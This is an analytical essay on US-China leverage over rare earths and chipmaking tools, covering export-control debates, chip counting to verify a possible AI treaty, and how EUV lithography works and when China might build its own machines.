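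Teer, an analyst at the EU's security institute, explains how China might keep this power while using it. Beijing cut exports sharply in the spring of 2025, then let most of them partly recover later in the year under close control. A complete stop would have set off an all-out effort to replace China as a supplier. Moderate scarcity still raises foreign companies' costs and keeps them from building stockpiles that would strengthen their governments in negotiations. Licence applications must describe products and production sites, so they also show Beijing where a later cut-off would hurt most.

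### The steps after mining and refining

Most of the projects Camba lists are mines and refineries. Rhodium Group argues that these will not end the dependence, because China also dominates the manufacture of the intermediate goods that contain the minerals. Its main example is gallium, whose raw production and final use are fairly widespread, but China dominates the steps in between, from refining to making wafers and LEDs. A new refinery in Australia or Texas helps little if the only large customers for its output are factories in China.

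Support for mining can make the problem worse. In February 2026 the United States proposed that 54 countries adopt a minimum price for critical minerals, with tariffs to keep out cheaper material. Mines and refineries inside the group would earn more, but its magnet makers would pay more than competitors who buy from China. The magnet makers could then lose export orders, and after them the motor makers and carmakers who buy their magnets, leaving the group to import finished goods instead of metals. Each industry that lost business would ask for its own tariff. Rhodium Group finds a precedent in Japan, where a decade of effort to buy fewer Chinese rare earths appears to have sped up magnet makers' move to countries where they could use Chinese inputs freely.

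Governments would find intermediate manufacturing harder to rescue than mining. These businesses earn low margins, need experienced workers and specialised suppliers, and make hundreds of different products, so a subsidy for a single plant achieves little. The allies also compete with one another in cars, machinery and electronics, which gives each a reason to favour its own factories. China can also interfere with attempts to leave its supply chains. In February 2026 it put 20 Japanese firms under controls, including TDK, a major magnet maker outside China.

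China's position could still weaken. The Economist's *Xi Jinping’s weaponisation of rare-earth elements from China will ultimately backfire* notes that BMW and Renault already sell electric cars whose motors contain no rare earths, and buyers who redesign their products this way need no new mine or magnet factory. CSIS also thinks the controls backfired. It finds that the US government has committed more than $7.3 billion to rare earth projects, but that output has risen only modestly. Teer expects American, Japanese and European projects to fall short of the volume and range of Chinese production over the next decade.

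### What Washington has already given up

Those who rate China's position highly can point to the October 2025 truce as an actual test. Levin (2026), in *America Has Lost Its Leverage Over China*, argues that the truce in effect gave Beijing a veto over American export controls. Washington shelved a rule that would have covered the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies and agreed not to aim new controls at Chinese entities. In return, China paused its most sweeping mineral controls. Levin considers the exchange lopsided because the United States gave up a whole category of policy, while China set aside only one measure.

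Others describe the American motive similarly. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, writes that the rare earth controls "spooked" Washington into a technology détente. Xiong and Weiss (2026), in *How China Found Its Most Potent Weapon*, say that Beijing used its near monopoly effectively against Trump's trade war. Camba also accepts that the threat won a pause in the subsidiaries rule, but treats this as a short-term gain for which China gave up some of its future power.

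The outcome may also reflect how well each side had prepared more than who depends on whom. In *The Fault Lines in China's Power*, Ratner (2026), a former senior Pentagon official, argues that Beijing had spent years finding out where it could squeeze Washington, while the United States was not ready to exploit China's own many weaknesses. If so, a better-prepared administration could have held out for more, even with no change in who controlled the machines and minerals.

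### Beijing's stated reasons

The Chinese government denies using minerals as a weapon. Its commerce ministry, MOFCOM, said in October 2025 that medium and heavy rare earths have important military uses, and that controlling them at a time of frequent wars serves peace and non-proliferation. It said the controls were not bans and promised to approve every compliant application for civilian use. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) cites national security and national interests as its purpose and in principle bars exports to foreign militaries. A week later, the ministry added that it was not targeting any country, according to Xinhua's *China to optimize rare earth export controls, facilitate legitimate trade* (2025).

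But the ministry's October statement also lists grievances against the United States. The ministry said that American controls cover more than 3,000 items and China's about 900, and that the American rules can apply to foreign goods with no minimum share of American content. It accused Washington of a "double standard" and complained that the subsidiaries rule, which affected thousands of Chinese companies, came within 20 days of trade talks in Madrid. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) notes that a ministry spokesman presented the Chinese controls partly as a response to that rule.

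These two justifications do not fit together well. A government that restricts metals purely to keep them out of weapons has no obvious reason to suspend the restriction as part of a trade deal. The same is true of Washington, which defended its subsidiaries rule on security grounds and then suspended it in the same deal.

Chinese law openly provides for retaliation. The 2020 export control law authorises countermeasures against countries that abuse export controls to harm China's security or interests (Carnegie Endowment). Regulations issued in March 2026 let government departments restrict trade with foreign organisations in response to discriminatory supply chain measures (Mok, *State Council, Provisions on the Security of Industrial and Supply Chains*, 2026). According to Xinhua's *China issues regulations on industrial, supply chain security* (2026), the regulations aim to prevent risks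 and keep global supply chains stable.

Foreign analysts often trace the strategy to a speech President Xi Jinping gave to a Communist Party economic commission in April 2020. In the speech, *Major Issues Concerning China's Strategies*, Xi called for "assassin's mace" technologies, meaning ones that give a decisive advantage, and for making international production chains more dependent on China. The English versions differ on the purpose. In the translation CSIS published, China would gain a deterrent "based on artificially cutting off supply to foreigners". The Chinese sentence reads more naturally as deterring foreigners from cutting off China's supplies, and the official English text (2021) also gives it this meaning. But the official text softens the call for greater foreign dependence on China into one for deeper Chinese involvement in global industry.

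Teer treats the speech as background to the mineral controls. Xi named high-speed rail, power equipment, new energy and communications equipment as strong industries, but not rare earths. He also wanted China to have at least one alternative source for every important product, and opposed turning supply chains into weapons. Beijing can reconcile these positions by calling its own controls defensive, though this makes little difference to a carmaker waiting for a licence.

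### The questions that divide the two cases

Both sides of the argument accept that a mineral cut-off works faster than a tool ban, and that other countries could eventually process their own rare earths. They disagree about how long each form of control will last and how much damage it can do in the meantime, which depends on five questions of fact:

- How soon can China build its own advanced lithography machines? Camba and McGuire need this to take much longer than replacing Chinese minerals. If the two take about equally long, the tool controls have no special staying power.
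- How many AI chips can China make before then? With enough output from its immersion machines, China would pay more for computing power but would not have to go without it.
- How soon can other countries separate heavy rare earths in quantity? Camba hopes for substantial new capacity by the early 2030s, though more slowly for the heavy elements, and Teer does not expect a full replacement within a decade.
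- Do the mineral controls reach AI chip production at all? A cut-off that stopped car plants and left TSMC running would still give Beijing something to bargain with, but it would not directly slow the development of frontier AI.
- Will the allies stay together? The United States cannot maintain the lithography ban without the Netherlands, and it needs Japan for other tools. Both countries also buy Chinese minerals, so Beijing can put pressure on them directly.

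## Whether to use that control at all: the cases for restraint

Some analysts doubt that governments should use their supply-chain choke points at all, or want them to do so sparingly. Cutting off supply may push customers to build replacements, which would end the supplier's leverage, and mutual dependence may be keeping the rivalry between countries from getting worse. Some AI researchers also value the concentrated chip supply because it would help governments enforce an agreement on AI.

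### Whether a cut-off creates its own competitors

A supplier that stops selling can lose its lead because its customers spend their money on a rival product, which improves as it sells, and because it has less revenue for research. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued this about China. In May 2025 he called the American chip controls a failure, because Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years. Arab News' *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a ‘failure’* (2025) quotes him as saying that the controls gave Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster. He later put the share at zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*, and argued that American companies could spread American AI technology by staying in the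 market. The zero can only describe a point in time, since Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, cite an estimate by the advisory firm Hutong Research that Nvidia had 55% of the market in 2025.

Nvidia has a lot of money at stake. *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) reports that the company wrote down $5.5 billion of inventory after Washington began to require licences in 2025. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) puts its licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion in the last quarter before it stopped shipping. Toolmakers, which sell heavily to China, have a similar interest. These companies would have reason to make this argument whether or not it is right.

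Scholars with no commercial stake have reached similar conclusions. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that export controls have done little in the long run to stop technology from spreading, and recommends investing in further innovation instead. One of its examples is the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, which reportedly used a few thousand H800s, weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls, and made up for the slow connections between them with better software. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a CSIS study by Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch, who warn that Chinese firms are designing American parts out of their products. Yoon and colleagues reach a more qualified result with a game-theoretic model, which Ansari summarises in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). In their model, very strict controls can backfire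 by speeding up the rival's own innovation, while very lax ones let evasion continue.

Lost revenue is the weaker half of the argument, at least for chips. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose 103% in the results it published in November 2026 (Tao and Chi, 2026, *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*). As long as TSMC's advanced lines are fully booked, chip companies will usually find another buyer for an accelerator that doesn't go to China. A second CSIS study, by Schumacher in 2024, found no harm to innovation across thirty firms. Toolmakers may find it harder to replace their Chinese customers.

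The usual reply to the other half is that China was going to build its own chip industry anyway. *Mutually Assured Disruption* (Christensen, 2023) dates the push for self-reliance to about 2006, under the label "Indigenous Innovation", and lists American restrictions as one of several later causes, along with the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) cites press reports from 2016 that China planned to spend "colossal sums" on semiconductors, six years before Washington's broad controls of October 2022. If Beijing will pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington does, foreign sales only help China. Its foundries learn on foreign machines, and its developers train better models on American chips in the meantime. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes selling China either powerful chips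 or chipmaking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*.

Beijing's conduct in 2026 supports this reply. It withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s, a more advanced Nvidia chip, to enter from Hong Kong, and it urged Chinese firms to use domestic processors. Offering China such chips will not keep it dependent on them if its government turns them away.

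Despite their government's plan, Chinese companies mostly bought from Nvidia when they could. In November 2026 Washington barred data centres outside the United States from supplying Chinese clients with large amounts of computing power without a licence. Kok and colleagues report that the new rules are likely to make home-grown chips a priority rather than a back-up plan, so controls probably do speed up the replacement of foreign chips. They also do immediate damage, because data centres abroad supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. Tencent's president said that the rules set "everyone back in China".

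SMIC cannot quickly turn the extra demand into extra chips, because it is already running at 98% of capacity and some buyers wait more than a year for the latest processors. Selling it lithography machines would ease that shortage by helping it make more Chinese accelerators, whereas selling accelerators to China takes orders away from Chinese chip designers. The argument that controls are self-defeating is therefore stronger for chips than for tools.

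### Mutual dependence as a deterrent

Christensen has a different reason for opposing a broad economic separation. He thinks shared supply chains are part of why no two countries in East Asia have gone to war since China invaded Vietnam in 1979. Beijing has put sanctions on Taiwanese fruit and soft drinks, but has largely spared the electronics and telecommunications goods that make up about 70% of Taiwan's exports to the mainland, because Chinese factories need them. As of 2023, it had also apparently not sold Russia weapons in large numbers, and Christensen thinks this was almost certainly because it feared sanctions.

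Natalucci and Rebucci (2026), in *Chips & tokens at the fault lines*, compare the position of the United States and China to nuclear deterrence. Under mutually assured destruction, neither nuclear power attacks, because the other could still retaliate with devastating force. In the economic version, Washington can withhold chip technology and Beijing can withhold processed minerals, and each would need several years to replace what it lost. The two need not be equally strong, as long as the weaker one can do enough damage in return to deter an attack. In 2025 both governments escalated and then suspended their newest controls without revoking them, which Natalucci and Rebucci liken to "keeping warheads on alert while agreeing not to launch". They also find that by the end of 2025 companies mentioned Chinese restrictions on earnings calls almost as often as American ones.

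This evidence suggests that the United States is not the only side that can escalate. It does not show that both sides are holding back, because the same events also fit Levin's reading, in which Washington backed down and Beijing gave up little. Mentions on earnings calls measure what worries executives, which may differ from the damage a cut-off would do.

The analogy also has weaknesses. A nuclear exchange could destroy both countries within hours, so their leaders have little need to work out who would suffer more. But a mineral cut-off works faster than a ban on new machines, so Beijing may win a concession before the American ban has done much damage. A government can also apply economic pressure in small amounts, as Teer says Beijing did in 2025, and stay below the level that would provoke full retaliation.

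The United States is also already using much of its economic leverage. Christensen counts the ban on advanced chip technology as "brute force", a term from the deterrence theorist Thomas Schelling, because it is meant to keep China weaker however China behaves. A deterrent threat works only if the target believes it can avoid the punishment by complying. Christensen worries that if unconditional bans spread to ordinary trade, Beijing will expect to lose that trade anyway, and the threat of sanctions will be less effective at deterring an attack on Taiwan.

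Nuclear deterrence has lasted partly because neither side could escape it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, which kept both of them vulnerable. Washington and Beijing, by contrast, are spending money to become less vulnerable. Natalucci and Rebucci accept that the balance could break down if either succeeds. They cite estimates that meaningful independence from Chinese rare earth processing would take at least five years, and that China would need 5 to 10 years to produce its own EUV machines or design software. A government that expects its leverage to fade has a reason to use it while it lasts. CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster, replies that great powers have always had some ties to restrain them and gives royal marriages as an example, but many wars broke out despite such marriages.

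Natalucci and Rebucci expect the conflict to move to new areas rather than end. The American rule on overseas data centres, which came a year into the trade truce, fits that expectation. Mutual dependence may deter the most damaging measures but still allow many smaller ones.

### Counting chips to verify an AI agreement

Some researchers fear that the most capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe and want governments to agree on limits to their development. Each government would then need to check that the others were keeping to the limits. Chips are physical objects, so they are easier to track than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and hide. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that large AI data centres are conspicuous, that very few companies make the chips, that suppliers can refuse a buyer, and that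 inspectors can count the chips. They estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022 were AI chips for data centres.

A count is useful because the number of chips limits how much computation anyone can put into training a model:

C = N × r × u × t

Here C is the total number of arithmetic operations, N the number of chips, r the most operations each chip can do per second, u the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, and t the time in seconds. The usual unit is the H100, an Nvidia accelerator that can do about 2 × 10^15 simple operations per second. Sixteen of them, running at half speed, need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) uses this calculation to set the limits in its draft treaty. The treaty would require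 monitoring of training runs above 10^22 operations, ban those above 10^24, and require every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to be kept at a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025.

The count would start at the factories. Shavit (2023) notes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at 14 nm or below. An international body would watch their production lines, for instance with continuous video of the key machines, and record how many AI chips they made. The wafers then go to other, more numerous plants for cutting and packaging, so the scheme needs a chain of custody in which the last known holder is responsible for anything that goes missing. When a chip reaches its final owner, the body records the chip's identification number and the owner's name in a directory, and the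 owner reports any resale or damage.

Inspectors would then visit data centres and compare a random sample of chips with the directory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes such visits for existing American controls: inspectors match serial numbers with the records, look for tampered labels and check that the equipment runs. If the factories have made more chips than the owners can show, some are missing.

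Scher and colleagues would also track high-bandwidth memory and halt AI chip production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but a sale of chipmaking equipment would need the consensus of the treaty's executive council. The rule for equipment is stricter because chips are typically useful for only a few years, while a country that joined, built factories and then left could go on making chips for many years.

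Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further work. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre of 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts, but may miss smaller ones, and a government might be able to hide a site with up to 100,000. The 16-chip limit in the draft treaty is far below what satellites can detect, so enforcing it would depend on sales records, police work and whistleblowers. Tracking production would at least stop new chips from joining the hidden ones, so the search would only have to be done once.

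All of this becomes harder if China no longer needs foreign suppliers. If Beijing joined the agreement, inspectors would have more plants to watch but could count in the same way. But other governments would need Beijing's cooperation to see those plants, and could no longer stop their output by withholding machines or parts. Shavit suggests finding new factories by tracking sales of lithography equipment, but this would miss a plant equipped with Chinese machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today because it would be too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years.

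If Beijing stayed out, chips made in China would never enter the directory, and the count would limit only what the members could train. If it joined and later left, it could keep making chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) acknowledges a similar weakness in shared export controls, which are hard to protect against a country that later decides to break the agreement.

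Ansari argues that the time to use this control is limited. Meters built into chips could record how much computation each chip does, but he cites estimates of 18 months to 4 years to develop them and another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. The total, five and a half to eight years, is about as long as China may need to produce its own EUV machines or design software. Counting chips at the factory does not require these meters, so it could begin sooner.

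Export controls may shorten the period in which AI can be governed through chips. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying China AI chips gives it a stronger reason to build a supply chain without American involvement, which would make such governance harder. Selling China chipmaking machines would have the same result more directly. Someone whose main aim is a verifiable agreement therefore has reason to allow more chip sales to buyers who accept tracking, while keeping the controls on machines.

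## How an EUV machine works and how long China would need to build one

Camba and McGuire's case for lasting American leverage holds only if a lithography machine is much harder to replace than a rare earth refinery. China already has a prototype EUV machine that produces light, though it had made no working chips when Reuters reported on it in December 2025. A state-owned company has also begun building immersion DUV machines in small numbers. Forecasts for Chinese EUV range from 2027 to the mid-2040s, largely because the forecasters are predicting different events.

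### Why a shorter wavelength prints finer lines

Engineers describe how fine a pattern a lithography machine can print by its half-pitch. In a row of parallel lines, the pitch is the distance from one line to the next, and the half-pitch is half of that, or the width of one line if the lines and gaps are equal. The finest half-pitch a single exposure can print is

half-pitch = k1 × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light. The numerical aperture, NA, measures how wide a cone of light the optics focus to a point on the wafer. It equals the sine of half the cone's angle, multiplied by the refractive index of whatever is between the optics and the wafer. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, such as the light-sensitive coating and the design of the mask, and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

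| Machine | Wavelength (nm) | NA | k1 | Half-pitch (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 | 1.35 | 0.28 | 40 |
| EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 13 |
| High-aperture EUV | 13.5 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 8 |

For decades toolmakers got finer lines mainly by shortening the wavelength. TrendForce (2025) lists 436 and 365 nm for the early machines, then 248 and 193 nm for DUV. At 193 nm, toolmakers raised the numerical aperture (NA) instead. NA cannot exceed 1 in air, but water has a higher refractive index, which lets immersion machines reach 1.35. EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than 193 nm, but EUV machines print lines only about three times finer, mostly because their mirrors work with a much narrower cone of light. ASML's High-NA machines use larger mirrors to recover part of the lost resolution.

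The half-pitch also shows which machine a node needs. The tightest wiring on a typical 28 nm process has a half-pitch of about 45 nm, which an immersion machine can print in one exposure. On TSMC's 7 nm process the half-pitch is 20 nm, which an immersion machine can print in two passes. On TSMC's 5 nm process it is 14 nm, which requires either EUV or more immersion passes, the route open to Chinese foundries.

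### From tin droplet to wafer

Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses.

An EUV machine makes its light from tin. A nozzle releases a stream of molten droplets, each thinner than a hair, and a laser fires at them 50,000 times a second, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). In ASML's production machines, a first pulse flattens each droplet and a stronger one turns it into plasma at around 200,000 °C, which gives off EUV light. A curved mirror collects the light, and hydrogen gas keeps tin debris off the mirror.

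An ordinary mirror would absorb nearly all of this light. The German company Zeiss builds its EUV mirrors from dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each pair about 7 nm thick, so that the faint reflections from all the layers add up. Even these mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light, so after ten of them 2.8% remains (0.7^10). If small defects cut each mirror's reflectivity to 65%, only 1.3% would remain, less than half as much. A single mirror takes months to make, so engineers who get one wrong wait months to try again.

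A commercial machine therefore needs a very bright source. ASML's production sources deliver roughly 600 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, and ten mirrors would leave at most 17 watts. The coating on the wafer also needs a high dose, because an EUV photon carries 14 times the energy of a 193 nm photon. The same dose therefore contains far fewer photons, and their random scatter leaves ragged lines. A weak source can still print a pattern, but slowly. If a 600-watt source takes 10 seconds to expose a wafer, a 15-watt source takes almost seven minutes.

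The light then reflects off the mask, whose pattern is four times its final size, and more mirrors shrink the image onto the wafer. The light covers only a narrow strip of the pattern at any moment, so separate stages move the mask and the wafer past it in sync, with the mask moving four times as fast, until one rectangular field is printed. The wafer stage then moves to the next field. The error in lining up one layer with the next, called the overlay, is about 2.5 nm on ASML's best immersion machines.

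ASML depends on other companies for some of the hardest parts. Zeiss supplies the optics through a subsidiary that works only with ASML, which owns 24.9% of it. Trumpf, another German company, supplies the lasers. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, the American company that developed the light source. ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to other firms, according to Low and colleagues, so a Chinese toolmaker has to replace the suppliers as well as ASML.

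An EUV machine costs around $250 million, according to Reuters, and an immersion machine costs nearly $90 million, according to Bloomberg figures in TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). ASML rates its current standard EUV model at 220 wafers an hour, compared with 330 for its fastest immersion machines. The high-aperture version of the EUV machine costs about $400 million, according to a DIGITIMES headline listed beside Chen (2026), *US raises alarm over possible EUV machine in China*. That version prints a field half as large, so the biggest AI accelerators would need two exposures side by side for each layer. TSMC is declining to buy it, according to the same list of headlines, so a Chinese copy of the standard machine would be enough to reach the processes TSMC uses now.

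### ASML's path from first tools to commercial use

Laboratories studied EUV in the 1980s, and commercial development began in 1997 with an American consortium, EUV LLC, which ASML joined in 1999. ASML had a working prototype in 2001. In 2006 it shipped its first EUV machines, called Alpha Demo Tools, for research rather than production. It released a fuller prototype, the NXE:3100, in 2010 and its first model for high-volume production, the NXE:3400B, in 2017. Samsung and TSMC started using EUV commercially in 2019 for 7 nm chips, and TSMC began using it for 5 nm production in 2020.

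Much of this time went into the light source. ASML tried xenon as the fuel before it settled on tin, and by 2018 its sources produced 250 watts, less than half of what they produce today. The work lost money for well over a decade. Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought stakes in ASML to keep the work going, and TSMC's engineers worked so closely with ASML's that the TSMC director in charge of EUV called them "one team". Nikon and Canon also worked on EUV but never brought an EUV machine to market.

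Low and colleagues conclude from this history that the slow part is making a machine reliable enough to use profitably in a factory. AMD and IBM reported a working test chip with an EUV-printed layer in 2008, eleven years before anyone sold chips made this way.

### The Shenzhen prototype

The Chinese prototype is in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. People with knowledge of the project told Reuters anonymously that a team of former ASML engineers completed the machine in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's, and that it fills nearly a whole factory floor. An ASML machine is about the size of a school bus. The team first tried to match that size, failed, and then made its own many times larger to get more power. Some recruits worked under false names, and signing bonuses in the wider recruitment drive started at $420,000 to $700,000.

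Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes involved, which employ thousands of engineers. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that Chinese EUV machines are in development but gave no timetable, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. The main obstacle is the optics, because the team has struggled to get mirrors comparable to Zeiss's. An institute in Changchun made the prototype operational by feeding EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still need considerable refinement.

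The prototype also contains many foreign parts. The team salvages components from older ASML machines, buys others second-hand through intermediaries, and uses export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates, each filmed by a camera at their desk, take components apart and reassemble them, and earn a bonus when they succeed. Using foreign parts lets China learn how to integrate an EUV machine before its own suppliers are ready, but it makes a working prototype weak evidence that those suppliers could equip more machines.

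### Chinese light sources

Several Chinese groups are working on the light source, and their published figures can be roughly compared with ASML's. Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, leads a team in Shanghai whose design converts 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light. Tom's Hardware puts the commercial requirement at about 5.5%. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology uses a laser-assisted electrical discharge to make its plasma and has reached about 100 watts, a sixth of ASML's output.

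In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a start-up founded in 2024, showed an EUV light source at an industry fair in Shanghai. The company claims that 90% of the parts are Chinese and that mass production is three to five years away. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names power and long-term stability as the main remaining problems. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) lists a 1,000-watt laser, conversion efficiency above 2%, output above 15 watts and 100 hours of continuous running. According to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026), nobody has confirmed that the system on display was the model with those specifications.

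Langdao describes this model as a low-power source. At 2% conversion, a 600-watt source would need a laser of at least 30,000 watts, thirty times the power of the one Langdao uses. The droplets, mirrors and cooling would have to withstand that laser. At 5.5% conversion, the minimum would be about 11,000 watts. Langdao is developing a separate high-power model, which it says has passed the proof-of-principle stage.

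Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, compares the device to the sources that Esol, a South Korean firm, builds for inspection equipment, which can also print a pattern but have little bearing on commercial chipmaking. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports his view that such announcements may be meant to persuade Washington that its controls are futile. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-funded projects are under pressure to show results. These motives are a reason to discount the three-to-five-year estimate, which in any case covers only the light source. They matter less for the Shenzhen prototype, because the project's managers tried to keep it secret.

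### Domestic immersion DUV machines

Chinese immersion machines would matter sooner, because China's most advanced factories already run on imported ones. For most of the past two decades, SMEE, a state-backed company in Shanghai, was responsible for developing them. It built a prototype 90 nm machine without immersion in 2011 and has sold hardly any since. Its later machine for 28 nm chips is known mainly from announcements and rumours. As recently as 2023, a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had "ever dared" to switch on a domestic lithography machine in its factory.

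A younger company, Yuliangsheng, has moved faster and had an immersion machine in testing at SMIC by September 2025. Yuliangsheng grew out of SiCarrier, an equipment maker that the Financial Times says has close ties to Huawei, though Huawei denies any affiliation. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Huawei as a project manager that pays the suppliers and gets their machines into factories that would otherwise avoid them.

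In July 2026 a source told Reuters that a little-known state company, Shanghai Aishengna, had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE and begun producing immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The company plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). A day later DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered the first five. ASML supplies about 130 immersion machines a year, so 20 would equal about 15% of its output.

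The 28 nm figure refers to the node the machine suits, whose wiring can be printed with a single immersion exposure. In principle the same machine can make 7 nm chips through multipatterning. That depends heavily on overlay, how accurately each pass lines up with the last, and Aishengna has published neither the machine's overlay nor its speed. When ASML's shares fell on the news, JP Morgan analysts argued that a handful of machines is not evidence of high-volume manufacturing, which requires yield, overlay, speed and reliability over thousands of wafer runs.

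These machines also still need foreign parts. The Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng's machine has projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If both statements are true, the lenses reached China indirectly, and the number of machines may depend on how many more lenses China can get. Other critical components come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware attributes the limit of five machines in 2026 to delays in supplying these parts. Japan could therefore slow the programme with its own export controls.

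But Aishengna has an advantage that SMEE lacked, because Chinese chipmakers now find it much harder to refuse domestic equipment. Since the end of 2025 Beijing has required them to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. American and Dutch controls also make ASML's machines harder to get, and the MATCH Act would end those sales. Chipmakers that can't buy from ASML have a reason to test even a mediocre Chinese machine, and ASML's own machines improved through testing on real wafers.

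### The suspicion that an ASML machine had reached China

Any estimate of China's progress would change if its engineers had a complete ASML machine to study. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had told ASML's executives in several meetings that the US government believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine, or any component specially designed for one, to China. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, notes that nobody has published evidence, and that the commerce department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof. Unnamed officials also accused ASML of exporting EUV-related equipment, which the company denies.

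An EUV machine would be hard to smuggle. It weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in large cargo planes, and needs lengthy installation and constant service. ASML therefore argues that one could hardly go missing or run without the company knowing. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that some industry observers ridiculed the suspicion of smuggling for this reason.

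ASML's denial covers only its own shipments, so it is compatible with Reuters' report that the Shenzhen team obtained parts from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets. The public evidence supports the claim that components and people reached China, but not that a whole machine did.

### How Low and colleagues reach the late 2030s

The most detailed public forecast comes from Low and colleagues, who wrote it in June 2026 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They measure how long ASML and the wider industry took to get from one milestone to another, and add that interval to the year China reached the first. They count a technology as achieved when foundries use it for large-scale commercial production.

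They apply the idea in two ways. The industry method starts at the beginning of each country's or industry's effort, and SMEE represents China for DUV. The product method matches the best Chinese machine to the ASML machine it most resembles.

| Milestone for Chinese machines | Method | Interval taken from history | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm chips with immersion DUV | Industry | 1988–2018, first DUV research tool to TSMC's 7 nm | 2002, SMEE begins | 2032 |
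| | Industry | 1991–2018, ASML's first 248 nm tool to TSMC's 7 nm | 2011, SMEE's first 248 nm tool | 2038 |
| | Product | 2007–2015, comparable tool to one capable of 7 nm | 2025, Yuliangsheng prototype | 2033 |
| | Product | 2007–2018, comparable tool to TSMC's 7 nm | 2025, Yuliangsheng prototype | 2036 |
| 5 nm chips with EUV | Industry | 1997–2020, EUV LLC to TSMC's 5 nm | 2015, "Made in China 2025" plan | 2038 |
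| | Industry | 1997–2020, EUV LLC to TSMC's 5 nm | 2021, Huawei takes a central role | 2044 |
| | Product | 2008–2020, later demo tool to TSMC's 5 nm | 2025, Shenzhen prototype | 2037 |
| | Product | 2006–2020, first demo tool to TSMC's 5 nm | 2025, Shenzhen prototype | 2039 |

Low and colleagues conclude that any forecast should start from the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV. They present these dates as base rates to adjust, not as final predictions, but conclude that a date in the 2020s would need strong justification.

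The results depend on a single company's history and on judgements about which machines are comparable. The product method would give 2035 if the Shenzhen prototype were as advanced as ASML's machine of 2010, and 2044 if it were closer to the first prototype of 2001. Low and colleagues reject the comparison with 2010 because the Chinese machine relies so heavily on foreign parts. For immersion DUV, newer evidence suggests a slightly earlier date. Low and colleagues expected Yuliangsheng to have something like ASML's 2009 model in 2027, but Aishengna started production in 2026. If Aishengna's machines are as good as that model, the same method gives 2032 to 2035.

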